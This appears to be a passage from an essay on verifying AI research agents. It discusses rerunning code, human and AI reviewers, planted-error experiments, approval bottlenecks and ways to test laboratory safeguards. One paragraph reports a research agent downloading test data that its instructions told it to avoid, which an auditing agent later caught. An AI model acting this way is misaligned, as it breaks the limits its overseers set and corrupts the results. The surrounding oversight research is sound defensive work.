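Rerunning code checks the steps from the data to the conclusion, but not whether the data describe the world correctly. Another agent that reran the friction program would get the same wrong coefficient.

A physical experiment is also much harder to repeat than a computation. The 936 agents' journal completed 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. In the dye experiment, each measurement takes about 15 minutes of instrument time, and people would have to prepare new reactions to test the chemistry again. Liu and colleagues tested each condition in a single reaction, so they could not show how much the yield would vary between repeats. Other experiments use up a rare sample or take months. Even an exact repeat may miss a fault if the same shifted lamp or bent microscope tip affects both runs.

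Even in computational research, many results are hard to check by rerunning the code. Of 24 research-agent systems in the survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, only 38% met its minimum standard for a "re-runnable artifact". The success of code-running reviewers is therefore good evidence that outside checks work for computational research with complete records, but weaker evidence that they work elsewhere. In a laboratory, the nearest equivalent to rerunning code is an independent measurement, preferably with a different instrument or method, and researchers have to decide which results justify the expense.

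### How well people catch errors

Human reviewers might catch errors that software misses. Queen and colleagues generated a paper from an agent's research on proteins, inserted errors that misrepresented the agent's code or research records, and gave eight reviewers an hour each to find them. All eight had the paper and the code, and half also had the research records and an auditing agent that could search them.

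| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and auditing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four people without the auditing agent found one planted error between them. The groups were very small, and only one had the records, without which some errors may have been impossible to find. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of the auditing agent from that of the records. Reports that matched no planted error may also have been valid criticisms. Still, an hour with the code was not enough for these reviewers to find plausible errors in an agent's paper.

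In the same project, an auditing agent discovered that the research agent had downloaded test data that its instructions told it to avoid. The auditor could identify the round of work in which this happened from the log, so the team didn't have to discard everything. They restored the project to the end of the previous round, blocked access to the source of the data and resumed from there.

People and agents also tend to notice different problems, which is a good reason to use both. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) found that AI reviewers caught errors in code and statistical method that human reviewers often missed, but were worse at judging interpretation and suggesting how to improve a model. The problems listed by the two groups barely overlapped.

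Neither AI nor human review guarantees that a conclusion is right. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents analysed the same datasets and reached opposite conclusions. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 137 of 160 analyses. Human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics examined 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers assigned to each, and 31 were approved by at least two. Approved analyses supported both sides of every question, so a reviewer who saw only one would not have known how much the answer depended on reasonable choices of method.

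Review also takes time. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe agents that produced research notes, draft papers and proofs within weeks, and estimate that reviewing it all fully would take them months. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, warn that finding and fixing an agent's mistakes may sometimes take more effort than doing the work another way. In the scolecite test, NeuDiff Agent saved nearly six hours, so an expert could spend another two hours on checks and still keep about two-thirds of the saving. The trade-off would be worse if an agent produced results in minutes but left a record that took days to read.

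If a person has to approve every action, the agent has to wait each time. If the dye experiment had required a signature for each injection, the agent could not have completed its longest stretch of unattended work. The team that built the atomic force microscope agent left out human approval of risky actions for the same reason. Approving a whole set of measurements in advance reduces the waiting, but the person then has to decide before seeing any results.

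Hosseini and colleagues propose that research teams name an "AI guarantor" who would take responsibility for the integrity of AI-assisted work. This would make it clear who is accountable for a mistake, but it would not make that person better at finding mistakes. In the same essay, they warn that researchers who hand over too much work to AI may lose the skills they need to check it.

### Can a check make up for poor reasoning?

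Ríos-García and colleagues found that scaffolds accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variance in success, and concluded that better software could not repair the model's reasoning. People who favour outside controls can reply that a check only has to stop bad results from getting through, even if the reasoning doesn't improve. The 1.5% also mainly reflects a difference in format, so we can infer little from it about independent measurements or gates that halt the work.

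The reply is sound as far as it goes, but how far depends on both the check and the model. Let e be the share of the agent's results that are wrong, d the share of wrong results that the check catches, and f the share of right results that it rejects by mistake. Among the results that pass, the share that are wrong is

e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The third row of the table uses the rates for the text-only referees, counting the corrected drafts as right results. The other figures are invented.

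| Results wrong before the check | Wrong results caught | Right results rejected | Results that pass | Wrong among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No check | No check | 100% | 30% |
| 30% | 90% | 10% | 66% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 69% | 62.5% | 36% | 26% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 18% | 50% |

A good check makes a fairly reliable agent much safer to use, while a poor one discards almost two-thirds of the agent's work and barely lowers the error rate. When the agent is usually wrong, as it might be on a hard research question, even the good check leaves half of the accepted results wrong. Rejecting a bad explanation also doesn't produce a better one, so discoveries still require a model or person that can reason well.

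Outside checks work better for physical safety than for scientific conclusions. A switch that cuts the power when someone opens a cover works equally well however often the model is wrong, provided that the designers foresaw the hazard. Controls can therefore contain many dangerous actions now, but their ability to contain false conclusions depends on evidence that doesn't come from the same model or the same faulty measurement.

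### Testing the safeguards

To measure how well checks contain failures, researchers would have to plant known faults and count how many get through. The same agents would do the same laboratory tasks with no checks, with each check alone and with all of them together. They would use cheap equipment and harmless materials. The faults should include settings outside the limits, stand-ins for incompatible reagents, false constants, misaligned sensors and conclusions that don't follow from the data. Some runs should contain no faults, so that researchers can measure how often the checks block good work.

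*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that tests record unsafe episodes, blocked or escalated actions, recoveries and human interventions as well as successes. A trial should also record the time people spend on approvals and reviews, and the share of wrong conclusions that reach the final report. The emergency stop needs its own test, in which a fault appears while the equipment is running and researchers measure how long the equipment takes to stop.

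Reviewers would then examine the finished work with only the report, with the full record and code, or with the record and a budget for new measurements. They would be people, agents built on a different model from the one that did the research, or teams of both. If reviewers with the record caught nearly all the false conclusions, laboratories could concentrate on keeping good records. If they caught the calculation errors but missed the false constants and misaligned sensors until they could take new measurements, the success of the 936 agents' code checks would not extend to laboratory experiments, and every important result would need some independent experimental test. If reviewers still missed many false conclusions after taking new measurements, outside checks could keep the laboratory safe but could not make up for the model's weak reasoning.
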